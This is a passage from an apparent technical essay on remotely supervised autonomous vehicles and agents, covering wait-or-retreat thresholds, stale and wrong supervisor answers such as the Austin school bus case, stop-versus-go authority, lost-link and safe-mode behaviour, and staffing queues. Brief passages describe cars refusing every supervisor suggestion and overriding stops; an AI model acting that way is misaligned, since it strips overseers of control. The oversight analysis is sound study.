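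Leaving a minimal risk condition may be harder than reaching it. According to Kröger and Brettin, EU rules allow a fully automated car to leave only after a person on board, a remote supervisor or the car's own checks have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. They also cite a 2024 international standard that always requires a person to take part. In Switzerland, if the automation cannot move the car, only a driver at the scene may do so, which could turn a wait of seconds into half an hour. Designers therefore have good reason to treat an ordinary pause at the curb separately from a formal minimal risk condition, because otherwise a car that pulls over for a 30-second question may need a person to release it.

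### When to retreat

Suppose a car at the cones can either stay in its lane or wait in a side street. To use illustrative figures, staying in the lane costs $0.50 a second because it holds up traffic, while waiting in the side street costs $0.05 a second, mostly in lost fares. Driving to the side street and back costs $20, including the risk of a crash.

Let a be the cost per second of holding, b the cost per second in the safer place, M the cost of the move, and W the remaining wait in seconds. Holding costs aW in total, and retreating costs M + bW. Retreating is cheaper if

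W > M / (a − b)

In this example that is 20 / 0.45, or about 44 seconds. If the exact wait is unknown, the car can use the expected remaining wait, because both costs increase linearly with W. This holds as long as the car's only options are to leave at once or stay until the answer arrives.

The limit varies enormously with the situation, as these illustrative cases show.

| Situation | Holding, per second | Safer place, per second | Cost of the move | Retreat if the expected wait is longer than |
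|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet curb | $0.06 | $0.05 | $20 | 33 minutes |
| City lane with cones | $0.50 | $0.05 | $20 | 44 seconds |
| Highway lane, shoulder free | $5 | $0.20 | $100 | 21 seconds |
| Highway lane, side sensor broken | $5 | $0.20 | $1,000 | 3.5 minutes |
| City lane, ambulance behind | $50 | $0.05 | $20 | 0.4 seconds |

On the highway, a car with a broken side sensor might wait where it is for a minute or two if it expects useful advice by then. If it needs a tow truck that takes half an hour, it should try to reach the shoulder, provided that this puts no one in more danger than the $1,000 represents. In the last row, the car should get out of the ambulance's way immediately. To notice the ambulance, a car that has stopped to wait needs to watch its surroundings as carefully as one that is driving.

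The car also has to repeat the calculation as the scene changes. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts pointed out that staying behind another vehicle may pose little risk at first, but that long hesitation can make the situation more dangerous as the traffic changes. Moving can also become harder. If other cars close up behind it, the car may have no way out, so it should leave before the limit if it detects a line forming.

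When staying put is dangerous enough, it may be worth retreating even if that causes damage. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in a registry of incidents, describes a Waymo that became stranded on a rail crossing on November 17, 2026. With the gates down and the warning lights flashing, the car reversed through the gate arm and got clear of the tracks, which it could not have done under a rule against ever breaking a barrier. The entry reports damage to the barrier but no collision with a train.

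### When the wait is unknown

The car often has no good estimate of how long the wait will be. It can then hold for 44 seconds and retreat if no answer has come. Computer scientists call this kind of decision the ski-rental problem, after a skier who must decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair without knowing how long the season will last.

| Actual wait | Hold until the answer | Retreat at once | Hold for 44 seconds, then retreat |
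|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $5 | $20.50 | $5 |
| 60 seconds | $30 | $23 | $43 |
| 600 seconds | $300 | $50 | $70 |

If the answer comes within 44 seconds, the car has made the cheapest choice. The worst case is an answer that arrives just after the car has committed to the move. The car has then spent $22.22 on holding and $20 on moving, a total of $42.22, which is 1.9 times the $22.22 that the cheapest choice in hindsight would have cost. The ratio is lower for longer waits. With other costs, the worst ratio is 2 − b/a, so it never exceeds 2. No other fixed time limit has a better worst case.

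This guarantee is useful for a new service that has no data. Once designers have records of past waits, they can usually do better, and the distribution of waits matters more than the average.

If waits are memoryless, the chance of an answer in the next second is always the same, however long the car has already waited. With an average wait of 20 seconds, a car that has heard nothing for 44 seconds should still expect to wait another 20. Holding costs $10 on average and retreating costs $21, so the car should keep holding. With an average wait of 60 seconds, holding costs $30 on average and retreating costs $23, so the car should retreat at once. It doesn't make sense to hold for a while and then retreat in either case, because the expected costs of the two options don't change as the car waits.

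When waits are long-tailed, most answers come quickly, but a few take very long, perhaps because the request was lost or because everyone is busy. The longer the car has waited, the more likely it is to be in one of the long waits. If 90 percent of answers take 10 seconds on average and the other 10 percent average 10 minutes, with memoryless waits within each group, the overall average is 69 seconds.

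| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Hold until the answer | $34.50 |
| Retreat at once | $23.45 |
| Hold for 44 seconds, then retreat | $11.45 |
| Hold for 36 seconds, then retreat | $11.34 |

The car should wait about half a minute before leaving, because nearly all the quick answers arrive by then. If it used only the average, it would leave at once, since 69 seconds is more than 44, and lose twice as much time as necessary. If no answer has arrived after 36 seconds, there is a 79 percent chance that the car is in the slow group, and the expected remaining wait is about 8 minutes.

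The best time limit comes from comparing one more second of holding with leaving now. Holding for another second costs $0.45 more than spending it in the side street, but saves the $20 move if the answer arrives during that second. Holding is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of an answer in the next second is above 0.45 / 20, or 2.25 percent. In the long-tailed example, that chance starts at about 9 percent and falls to 2.25 percent after 36 seconds. For memoryless waits, the chance never changes, so a time limit doesn't help. The comparison can mislead if the chance rises later. If the car knows that a supervisor will come on duty in 30 seconds, it should hold until then, even though an answer is unlikely before that.

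### What the companies report

Real waits seem to be short in normal operation. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, the average time from a request to receiving advice is "a matter of seconds," including transmission and the time the person needs to read and respond. The cars resolve most requests themselves even sooner. Retreating would rarely be worth the trouble for such a short pause.

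Markey had also asked for the worst case, but Waymo gave only the average. An average of a few seconds allows for some very long waits. If 99 percent of answers took 5 seconds and 1 percent took 10 minutes, the average would still be only 11 seconds. Long waits are also likely to occur together, because an event such as the 2025 blackout in San Francisco makes many cars request help at once. A car that has waited a minute without an answer should therefore not rely on the average.

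Aurora's trucks drive on highways, where waiting in a lane is especially dangerous. Interiano writes that the company has safety requirements for the case in which a remote specialist does not respond "for whatever reason." The truck should remain safe without a reply by carrying out a maneuver of its own, such as pulling off the freeway. This is stronger than a promise to answer quickly, because it still protects the truck if the supervisor has fainted or the request never arrived.

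Motional's car has usually stopped or is moving very slowly when it requests remote help. According to Motional's letter, the car stays in a minimal risk condition if remote help cannot resolve the problem. If the connection drops during an exchange, the car moves to a safe position, or remains in one, and comes to a controlled stop. Nuro writes that its vehicles automatically enter a safe state after a total loss of connection. Zoox's robotaxis can pull over without a connection, and Waymo's can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over.

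A lost connection is the easier problem, because the car can detect it. If the connection works but every supervisor is busy, the car gets no warning, so it needs its own time limit. Aurora's requirement covers this case more clearly than the other companies' accounts do, but it concerns the safety of the truck, which is not always enough. The Waymo in Austin was safe without a reply, but the ambulance still could not get past it. Designers could extend the requirement to cover everyone the agent might obstruct.

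### Using the waiting time

An agent can often do something useful while it waits. A coding assistant that has asked which of three branches to delete can run tests or look up who last changed each one. A car can look for another route or roll forward slightly to get a better view of the cones. Such work is safe if it is useful whatever the answer is and the agent can undo it. Even rolling forward may be impossible to undo, because a car that moves too close to the cones may no longer have room to turn around.

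Software agents can miss such dependencies more easily. Suppose an assistant asks whether the dates in a customer file put the day or the month first, and meanwhile writes code to find overdue bills. The code depends on the answer, even though it looks like a separate task. If the assistant assumes a format without saying so, it may finish before the reply arrives and then not recheck the code. It should record every assumption it makes while waiting, and should not leave a shared file locked while other people need it.

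The assistant can sometimes save time by preparing for the most likely answer. If there is an 80 percent chance that the user means the oldest branch, and the assistant needs 5 minutes to check what would be lost by deleting it, checking during a long wait saves 4 minutes on average. One time in five, the check wastes 5 minutes of computing. This is usually worthwhile when the assistant works on a separate copy, but it still has to wait for the user's answer before deleting the branch.

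The agent can also keep trying to answer its own question. At the cones, the car may see other cars pass through the lane or a worker remove the last cone. This works well when new evidence is likely to appear, as Waymo's experience suggests it often is, but it is less reliable when the car keeps checking the same evidence. Suppose each check has a 2 percent chance of wrongly finding that the lane is open. If the checks were independent, the probability of at least one wrong result in 30 checks would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45 percent. The real figure would be lower because successive camera images are similar, but a car that asks for help and then drives on after the first favorable check has still lowered its standard of evidence. It should require several consistent checks or a specific change in the scene.

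The car can also fail in the opposite way, by never settling on a plan. If two plans are about equally good, small changes in the camera image can make it switch back and forth between them without finishing either. It should take more than a tiny difference in the scores to make the car switch, at least while it is standing in someone's way.

### When time runs out

A time limit is only useful if the agent has something sensible to do when it expires. In the example above, the car retreats to the side street and keeps waiting. It could instead turn around and take another route, or carry out the plan it has proposed unless the supervisor objects, as the computer does at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

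Carrying out the plan is the riskiest of these defaults, because silence may mean either that the supervisor agrees or that nobody has seen the request. The car in the earlier example has a 3 percent chance of being wrong about the cones, and a mistake would cost $10,000, so the average loss from going ahead alone is $300. Waiting a minute for a reply doesn't lower that figure if nobody is there. If there is a 95 percent chance that a supervisor has studied the plan and would stop a wrong one, the average loss falls to $15.

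If turning around costs $30 in lost time, the car should proceed when it has good evidence that a supervisor is looking at its plan and turn around otherwise. The car needs confirmation that a person has opened its request, not just that the request has reached the control center, where it may be waiting behind 20 others. Even after opening the request, the supervisor may have looked away.

An agent that gets no reply should almost never take an irreversible action. A coding assistant that has asked which of three branches to delete can leave them all alone, since someone can delete the right one tomorrow. But an assistant that stops halfway through moving a database may leave a website unusable, so it needs a way to restore the old database without asking. Whatever the agent does while waiting, it should tell the supervisor, because a late answer may no longer fit the situation.

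### Lost links and safe mode

Waiting is harder for aircraft without a pilot on board, because most airplanes cannot stop in the air. When the control connection between the remote pilot and the aircraft is interrupted, which is called a lost link, the aircraft carries out a maneuver that its operators planned before the flight. It may continue along its route, circle at a preset point, or go to a chosen landing site. Its transponder can send the code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers that the link is down.

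The planned maneuver may not be the best one for the weather or traffic at that moment, but controllers who know it in advance can keep other aircraft away, which they could not do if the aircraft improvised. Cars benefit less from such planning because no one can clear a city street for them, but people around a stopped car would still find it easier to deal with if it behaved predictably.

A small drone with rotors that loses its signal can hover, land where it is, or return to its takeoff point. To return, it typically climbs to a preset height and flies straight back. This works well over open fields but fails if a crane on the way is taller than the preset height, and a drone under a bridge should not climb at all. Hovering keeps the drone near the place where it last had a signal, but drains the battery about as fast as flying does. Many drones therefore start the return only after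 the signal has been lost for a few seconds. This is the kind of time limit derived above, and it suits a link whose interruptions are mostly brief but occasionally last for the rest of the flight.

Spacecraft have an equivalent called safe mode. A spacecraft that detects a serious fault stops its normal work, switches off whatever it doesn't need, keeps itself at a safe temperature, and tries to restore or maintain contact with Earth. If it runs on solar power, it also turns its panels toward the Sun. It then waits for people to find out what went wrong.

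| | Aircraft with a lost link | Spacecraft in safe mode |
|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | No usable signal for a set time | A fault detected on board |
| What it does | Follows a planned route, returns or lands | Secures power, temperature and contact, and stops other work |
| How long it can wait | Minutes to many hours, until fuel or battery runs low | Often days or weeks |
| How it ends | The link returns or the aircraft lands | People find the cause and send commands |

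NASA's New Horizons probe went into safe mode on July 4, 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. Two demanding tasks running at once had overloaded its main computer, so the probe switched to its backup. A signal took about four and a half hours to reach Earth, so every exchange with the engineers took about nine hours. The probe returned to its scientific work on July 7. This slow repair was possible because the probe could stay in safe mode for weeks, whereas an aircraft waiting that long for a repair would have run out of fuel.

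Long silences are normal in space, so a spacecraft cannot treat every one as a fault. Many carry a timer that allows for days without a command before the spacecraft responds as if its receiver may be broken. In April 1978, controllers failed to send Voyager 2 any command for a week. Its timer ran out, and it switched from a working main receiver to a backup that turned out to be faulty. The spacecraft could not distinguish a broken receiver from a lack of commands, just as a remotely supervised car cannot distinguish a broken link from an absent supervisor.

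### Machines that may stop and machines that must keep working

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can respond to a fault by shutting down in a harmless state. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, and an elevator can brake. Other systems, such as an airplane in flight or a ventilator, have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault, at least in a reduced form.

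The same machine may belong to both groups at different times. New Horizons could lose three days of observations in early July without serious harm to its mission, but entering safe mode during the flyby would have meant missing many of the observations it had traveled nine years to make. Its engineers changed its fault response for the flyby, so that the probe would try to recover and rejoin its schedule instead of stopping to wait for instructions from Earth.

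A car can stop safely at a curb, but it needs enough backup steering, braking, power and sensing to get there after something has failed. This requirement is much easier to meet than an airplane's because the retreat is short. Suppose a backup system fails on average once every 1,000 hours, independently of the main system. The chance that it fails during a 30-second drive to the shoulder is about 1 in 120,000. The chance that it fails during the remaining 4 hours of a flight is about 1 in 250, so the airplane needs more than one backup. These figures don't apply if a single fault, such as a break in a shared power cable, can disable both systems.

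Kröger and Brettin discuss cars that have lost only part of their equipment, such as one of two power supplies. Such a car can still drive, but another fault could leave it without power. One option is to let it "limp" to a better place at reduced performance. By the reasoning above, a short drive to a parking lot may be acceptable where an hour's trip to the repair shop would not be.

Continuing to work while waiting matters more for a fleet than for a single car. One robotaxi stopped at a curb inconveniences few people, but a storm or traffic jam can stop dozens in the same neighborhood, where they need the same curbs and tow trucks. After the July 4 jam, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California's transportation secretary to consider not only whether the cars are safe under normal conditions but also whether they "can perform reliably during extraordinary ones" (KQED, 2026).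 That would require at least some of the cars to keep getting themselves out of trouble when no supervisor is free.

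## Checking the answer before acting on it

A supervisor's answer can be bad in two ways by the time it arrives. It may have been wrong when given, for example because the supervisor overlooked a worker behind the cones. Or it may be stale, meaning that it was right for the scene the supervisor saw, but the scene has changed, for example because a worker has since stepped into the road. Asking a second person helps catch wrong answers, but the delay makes stale ones more likely.

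### The school bus in Austin

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo passed a school bus that was picking up students in Austin, Texas. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the sequence of events in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

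The bus was heading west on an undivided street with two through lanes in each direction. It had stopped in the right lane with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, this time on the Waymo's side of the street, and a supervisor in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The Waymo and the car behind it then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without a crash.

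The answer seems to have been wrong from the start rather than outdated, since the stop arms were still out when the car passed. The NTSB's preliminary report does not explain why the supervisor said no or what they could see. The question combined two facts, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Other drivers passing the bus may also have made it look inactive, but that is speculation.

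Waymo's cars can reject a supervisor's advice, but that safeguard did not prevent this mistake, perhaps because the supervisor supplied a fact rather than a path. A car can refuse a path that leads into a cyclist it has detected, but it is harder for it to reject the answer to a question it asked because its own evidence was inconclusive. Once the car accepts that no signals are active, driving on appears lawful.

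The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The agency added a similar incident from March 25 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. The investigation was still open in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

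According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymos because most of the incidents it had identified came after a November 2025 software update meant to prevent them. NHTSA will look for the causes of the later incidents, and its findings may show whether other supervisors also gave wrong answers.

### How much one answer should count

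The car should treat a supervisor's answer as evidence and combine it with the evidence it already has. In an invented example, the car's software estimates a 90 percent chance that the signals are active. Supervisors wrongly answer "No" in 2 percent of cases where the signals are active, and correctly answer "No" in 98 percent of cases where they are not.

In 1,000 such stops, 900 buses have active signals, and supervisors wrongly say "No" to 18 of them. The other 100 buses have no active signals, and supervisors say "No" to 98. Of the 116 "No" answers, 18 are wrong, so after a "No" the signals are still active with a probability of 15.5 percent. The same calculation in odds is

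odds after the answer = odds before × (chance of "No" if active / chance of "No" if inactive)

Here the odds are 9 × 0.02 / 0.98, or 9 to 49. The next table shows the chance that the signals are active after one "No," assuming that supervisors are equally reliable whether or not the signals are active.

| Car's estimate before the answer | Supervisor wrong 0.5% of the time | Wrong 2% of the time | Wrong 5% of the time |
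|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 90% | 4.3% | 15.5% | 32% |
| 99% | 33% | 67% | 84% |

If the car was already 99 percent confident, even a supervisor who is right 98 percent of the time is more likely than the car to be wrong.

Whether 15.5 percent is low enough depends on the stakes. If passing an active bus costs $10,000 on average, counting the danger to children, and waiting another 30 seconds until the bus has finished costs $15, the car should go only if the chance of active signals is below 0.15 percent. One "No" would bring the chance that low only if the car's own estimate before it asked had been below about 7 percent. If passing an active bus cost only $100, the limit would be 15 percent, and 15.5 percent would still be slightly too high.

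If a second supervisor independently said "No" too, the chance would fall from 15.5 to 0.4 percent. But two people who look at the same picture often make the same mistake. If glare hides the stop arm so well that a second supervisor would repeat a first wrong "No" half the time, the second answer lowers the chance only to 8.6 percent. Showing the second person something new, such as a few more seconds of video or a view from another camera, would help more. The car and the first supervisor may also make the same mistake, but the formula assumes that whatever confuses one does not confuse the other.

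The supervisor's error rate is also hard to measure. An average over all requests includes many easy ones, while the answers that matter most come from hard cases. Mistakes can go unnoticed when the car and the supervisor agree. Koopman points out that most of the school bus reports come from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. Waymo writes in its letter to Senator Markey that it measures whether its staff answer correctly, but gives no error rate.

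It is sensible to let a single answer release the car when a mistake would be minor or the car's own evidence is weak. If the car's estimate always prevailed, there would be no point in asking a person, and the car might wait forever beside a parked bus with a jammed stop arm. But if the car has strong evidence of a signal that protects people, such as a stop arm, a contrary answer should lead to a narrower question, preferably put to a different person, with the arm marked on the video. The car should stay where it is in the meantime. Waiting causes little delay if the bus is picking up or dropping off children, because it will soon drive away.

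### How quickly answers go stale

If relevant changes to a scene come at random but at a steady average rate, the chance that an answer still holds after a given time is

exp(−rate × time)

In traffic that changes once every 20 seconds on average, the rate is 1/20 per second. An answer has about a 90 percent chance of still holding after 2 seconds and a 5 percent chance after 60 seconds. The next table compares this with other illustrative scenes. The last column shows how old an answer can be before its chance of still holding drops below 90 percent.

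| Scene | Average time between changes | Still holds after 2 seconds | Still holds after 60 seconds | Drops below 90% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a busy crosswalk | 5 seconds | 67% | almost never | 0.5 seconds |
| Traffic in the next lane | 20 seconds | 90% | 5% | 2 seconds |
| Cones with a crew at work | 10 minutes | 99.7% | 90% | 1 minute |
| Road closed overnight | 8 hours | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 51 minutes |

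The time runs from when the camera recorded the picture, not from when the supervisor replied. If the picture takes 0.25 seconds to reach the supervisor, who spends 8 seconds on it, and the answer takes another 0.25 seconds to return, the picture is 8.5 seconds old when the answer arrives. In the traffic example, the answer then has a 65 percent chance of still being valid. A connection with no delay would raise this only to 67 percent. For high-level rescue, the supervisor's reading and thinking time usually matters far more than network delay.

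When a supervisor thinks for longer, the answer is less likely to be wrong but more likely to be out of date when it arrives. Suppose a supervisor is wrong 5 percent of the time after 4 seconds and 2 percent of the time after 10. If network delay is negligible, the 4-second answer in the traffic example is right on arrival 78 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the 10-second answer. In the cones example, the figures are 94 percent for the 4-second answer and 96 percent for the 10-second one. An interface that rewards supervisors for speed therefore makes sense for some requests and does harm for others.

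The formula is crude because real changes are not always random. A traffic light changes on a schedule, and a school bus that has just opened its door will keep its signals on for at least several seconds.

### Expiry times, conditions and a last check

The simplest defense against a stale answer is an expiry time, after which the car ignores the answer and asks again if it still needs help. The car can include the picture's timestamp in its request and get it back with the answer. It then compares the timestamp with its own clock, so the clocks at both ends do not have to agree. May Mobility states in its letter that its system prevents vehicles from carrying out expired commands. The company lists this under cybersecurity, so one purpose may be to stop an attacker from recording a valid command and resending it later.

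An expiry time can also be too short. If answers expire after 2 seconds but supervisors need 8 to respond, every answer arrives too late, however often the car asks.

Attaching conditions to the answer avoids this. Instead of "go around the cones," the supervisor can send "go around the cones if the next lane is clear and nobody is on foot beside it." The car checks these conditions itself, so the answer can become stale only through a change they don't cover. If they cover 90 percent of the changes in the traffic example, uncovered changes come once every 200 seconds instead of every 20. After 60 seconds, the answer still holds with a probability of 74 percent instead of 5. But the car must be able to judge the conditions reliably. Telling the Waymo in Austin to go if the signals were off would have been little use, since whether they were off was the question it had sent.

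The car should check conditions when it acts, not when the answer arrives. Motional's letter describes such a check, and May Mobility's cars can also adjust a suggestion or delay acting on it. Waymo describes a case where a supervisor suggested a path and the car waited to take it because a cyclist was about to ride into it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the supervisor proposed merging back onto the road, and the car did so. The suggested path was still good after the wait, and the supervisor did not have to time the maneuver around a cyclist who may not have been in view when they drew it.

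Zoox's letter makes the broader claim that even if a supervisor's view is stale, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality." But the car can only compare the guidance with what it perceives, so the check works well for a cyclist only if the car has detected them. In Austin, the answer conflicted with reality, and the car still acted on it. A last check is therefore a good defense against stale answers, but a much weaker one against wrong answers about things the car cannot judge.

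The car must also keep checking after it starts to move. Halfway around the cones, it may find the next lane blocked, so it should know in advance how far it can go and still back out. Similarly, a user may approve deleting a branch just before a colleague adds new work to it. A coding assistant can store the identifier of the branch's latest change with the approval and delete the branch only if the identifier still matches. It has to compare and delete in a single operation, or the colleague could add the work between the two steps.

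### When the agent refuses every way out

All of these checks depend on the agent being allowed to refuse advice, which protects it against a tired supervisor, a misunderstanding, or an intruder in the control center.

The drawback is that an agent may refuse every suggestion, including the good ones. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that when Waymos stopped in intersections and traffic lanes during the 2025 San Francisco blackout, the cars may have been unable to accept anything their supervisors could recommend. He calls this the "I'm sorry, Dave" question, after the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses to let an astronaut back into his spaceship. Waymo's explanation, which Smith quotes, was that a backlog of requests delayed the answers. There is no public evidence that refusals caused the jams, but the companies' descriptions of their systems don't rule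 out the problem.

Offering more suggestions may not help when a car wrongly refuses a good one, because refusals usually have a common cause. A car that mistakes a cloud of steam for a wall will refuse every path the supervisor draws through it. If refusals were independent, a car that wrongly refuses 5 percent of good suggestions would refuse three good ones in a row only once in 8,000 attempts.

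The car should therefore report which check failed and mark the spot on the video. A supervisor who sees the steam marked as a solid object can correct the car's perception instead of drawing a fourth path. This gives the supervisor more power to cause harm, since the object might really be solid. The car can reduce that risk by creeping forward and stopping if another sensor confirms the obstacle.

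It also helps to separate the limits a supervisor may waive from those nobody may waive. Waymo's cars traditionally do not drive across private driveways, but the company shows a supervisor guiding a car on a narrow, blocked street to make more room for a truck. A rule against using driveways is a matter of property and courtesy, and a person can judge when to set it aside. No supervisor should be able to waive the rule against driving into a detected pedestrian. If the car's perception of a pedestrian is wrong, correcting it should require stronger evidence than one click. Some cars will remain stuck, and someone will have to retrieve them in person.

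### Why "stop" differs from "go"

The right to refuse makes more sense for "go" than for "stop." A car that wrongly refuses to go loses some time and may block a lane, while a car that wrongly goes can kill someone. Refusing is the more dangerous mistake with "stop," because ignoring a necessary stop can be fatal, while obeying an unnecessary one usually causes only a short delay.

A supervisor who sends "stop" has often noticed something that the car has not. If the car could overrule the command because it detects no danger, the command would fail when it was needed. But when the supervisor sends "go," the car can check the supervisor's view of the scene against its own.

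If the car can refuse a "go" command but must obey "stop," it moves only when neither it nor the supervisor objects. Suppose the car misses 1 percent of hazards and a supervisor who is watching independently misses 2 percent. Both then miss 0.02 percent of hazards. If either could start the car over the other's objection, about 3 percent would get through. The drawback of requiring agreement is more unnecessary stops. If each raises a false alarm in 5 percent of harmless situations, the car stays still in nearly 10 percent of them.

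The exception is when stopping would be dangerous. A car that receives a "stop" command while crossing railroad tracks should clear the tracks and then stop. On a highway, it should normally pull onto the shoulder first. This exception has to be narrow, because a car that may keep moving whenever it calculates that moving is safer can override almost any stop command.

Waymo's earlier trouble with school buses illustrates the danger. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. The software then classified some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus as obstructing it, and they drove on while its signals were still active. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to this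 behavior. It fixed the software so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped.

A car that could override a supervisor's "stop" for similar reasons might make the same mistake. Designers can instead limit such overrides to places the car can identify from a map, such as tracks, and to the shortest distance that gets it clear. They can also give supervisors two commands, "stop at the next safe place" and "stop now." The car should obey "stop now" even in a traffic lane. This command is for cases like the Cruise crash in San Francisco, in which a pedestrian was under the car and any further movement did harm.

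A command's age also matters less for "stop." A car should discard an old "go," but it can usually obey an old "stop" without much harm. Networks sometimes deliver messages out of order, so a "go" sent before a "stop" may arrive after it. If commands are numbered in the order they are sent, the car can ignore every "go" sent before the latest "stop" and wait for a new "go."

A car that must obey "stop" would also obey a forged "stop," though it can refuse a forged "go" that looks unsafe. An attacker could block a city's streets by sending a forged "stop" to a whole fleet. A command to stop many cars at once should therefore need a second person's approval, and should normally let each car reach a curb first.

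## Many agents and few supervisors

A supervisor who answers requests instead of steering can look after many cars, because most of them need no help at any given moment. The number of agents one supervisor can serve is the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again:

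fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a car drives for 10 minutes between requests and each request takes 1 minute, one person can serve 11 cars, because the other ten can drive while one gets help. Under direct control, the neglect time is close to zero, so the fan-out is 1.

Designers can raise the number of robots one person can supervise without getting more work done. A robot that moves at half speed meets obstacles half as often, which doubles its neglect time (how long it can work unattended). Better autonomy can also backfire if the instructions become harder to write. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that works alone for a long time but needs its orders in formal logic. They also expect interaction time to grow with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing.

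### Waiting and failing to notice

The formula assumes that the cars take turns perfectly. In practice two may need help at once, and a supervisor who is watching several machines may not notice that one is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both delays to the formula as a waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

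With an average wait of 30 seconds, the fan-out in the example falls from 11 to 7.7. The waiting time depends on the number of cars, so designers have to measure or simulate it for each fleet size. A waiting car also doesn't occupy the supervisor. The corrected figure is therefore only a rough upper limit on how many cars one person can keep working well, and Cummings and Mitchell present it as such.

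In the test, 12 people, most of whom had flown aircraft or served in the military, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defenses. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Each group of three people used a different version of the software. The simplest version showed the schedule as a text table. The most automated one armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

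Drones waited 35 seconds on average when they were queued behind others that needed attention, and 264 seconds when nobody noticed they needed help. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out in the harder session by 36 percent for the most automated version of the software and by up to 67 percent for the others.

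One version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to relieve them. Its users focused so much on improving the schedule that they neglected drones already in trouble. With only three people per version, such differences are tentative. The long unnoticed delays still show the value of help requests, because with them the supervisor doesn't have to notice problems that the agent has already detected.

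The 2025 dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* argues that the older formulas are too optimistic, partly because neglect time reflects the person's behavior as well as the robot's ability. Olsen and Goodrich had already observed that people who distrust a robot step in sooner, which shortens its measured neglect time even if the robot is no worse.

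### Forty-three cars per person

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or 43 cars per person. Waymo does not publish how long a request takes. If it takes 20 seconds, 70 people can answer 3.5 requests a second, so each car has to operate without help for about 14 minutes on average between requests.

That is probably more than enough in normal operation. Waymo's cars were providing more than 400,000 rides a week, so the staff could answer about five requests per ride. The real capacity is lower, because some of the 70 handle collisions and calls from emergency workers, and nobody can work without pause. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance dropped significantly once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Staying below that level would limit the staff to 2.45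 requests a second, or 2.9 per car per hour.

The fleet has grown since then. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports 4,000 cars in October 2026 and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. At 43 cars per person, 20,000 cars would need about 467 people on duty. With 70 people, each car could request help only once every 95 minutes. Waymo will presumably both hire staff and train its cars to request help less often.

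### Why the usual queueing formula fails in a surge

Call centers commonly choose their staffing with a formula called Erlang C. It gives the share of callers who have to wait, C, when n people are on duty and the calls amount to full-time work for a people, where a is the number of calls per second multiplied by the seconds each one takes:

C = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)! + X), where X = (aⁿ/n!) × n/(n − a)

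The average wait is C multiplied by the handling time and divided by n − a. For 70 people and 20 seconds per request, this gives:

| Requests per second | Staff busy | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 | 70% | 0.3% | Almost none |
| 3.0 | 86% | 15% | 0.3 seconds |
| 3.4 | 97% | 74% | 7 seconds |
| 3.5 or more | 100% | All, eventually | No limit |

The table relies on Erlang C, which assumes that calls arrive independently, at a steady average rate, for long enough that the queue settles. Under those assumptions, 70 people look safe until just before the limit. A blackout or an earthquake breaks all three assumptions, because many cars need the same help at the same time.

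Suppose requests rise to 5 a second. The staff answer 3.5, so the queue grows by 1.5 a second. After ten minutes, 900 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 257 seconds. If requests then fall back to 2.45 a second, the staff need another 14 minutes to clear the queue, which is longer than the surge lasted.

Daily averages do not show such events. If all 3,000 cars asked one question at the same instant and nothing else all day, the staff would be busy for 1 percent of the day. Erlang C, applied to the daily average, would predict no waiting, but the last car would wait 14 minutes.

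Requests can also cause more requests. A car that waits in an intersection blocks other cars, which then ask for help too. If every ten requests cause three more, and those cause more at the same rate, an initial 3 requests a second become 4.3, which is too many for staff who could have handled 3.

### The San Francisco blackout

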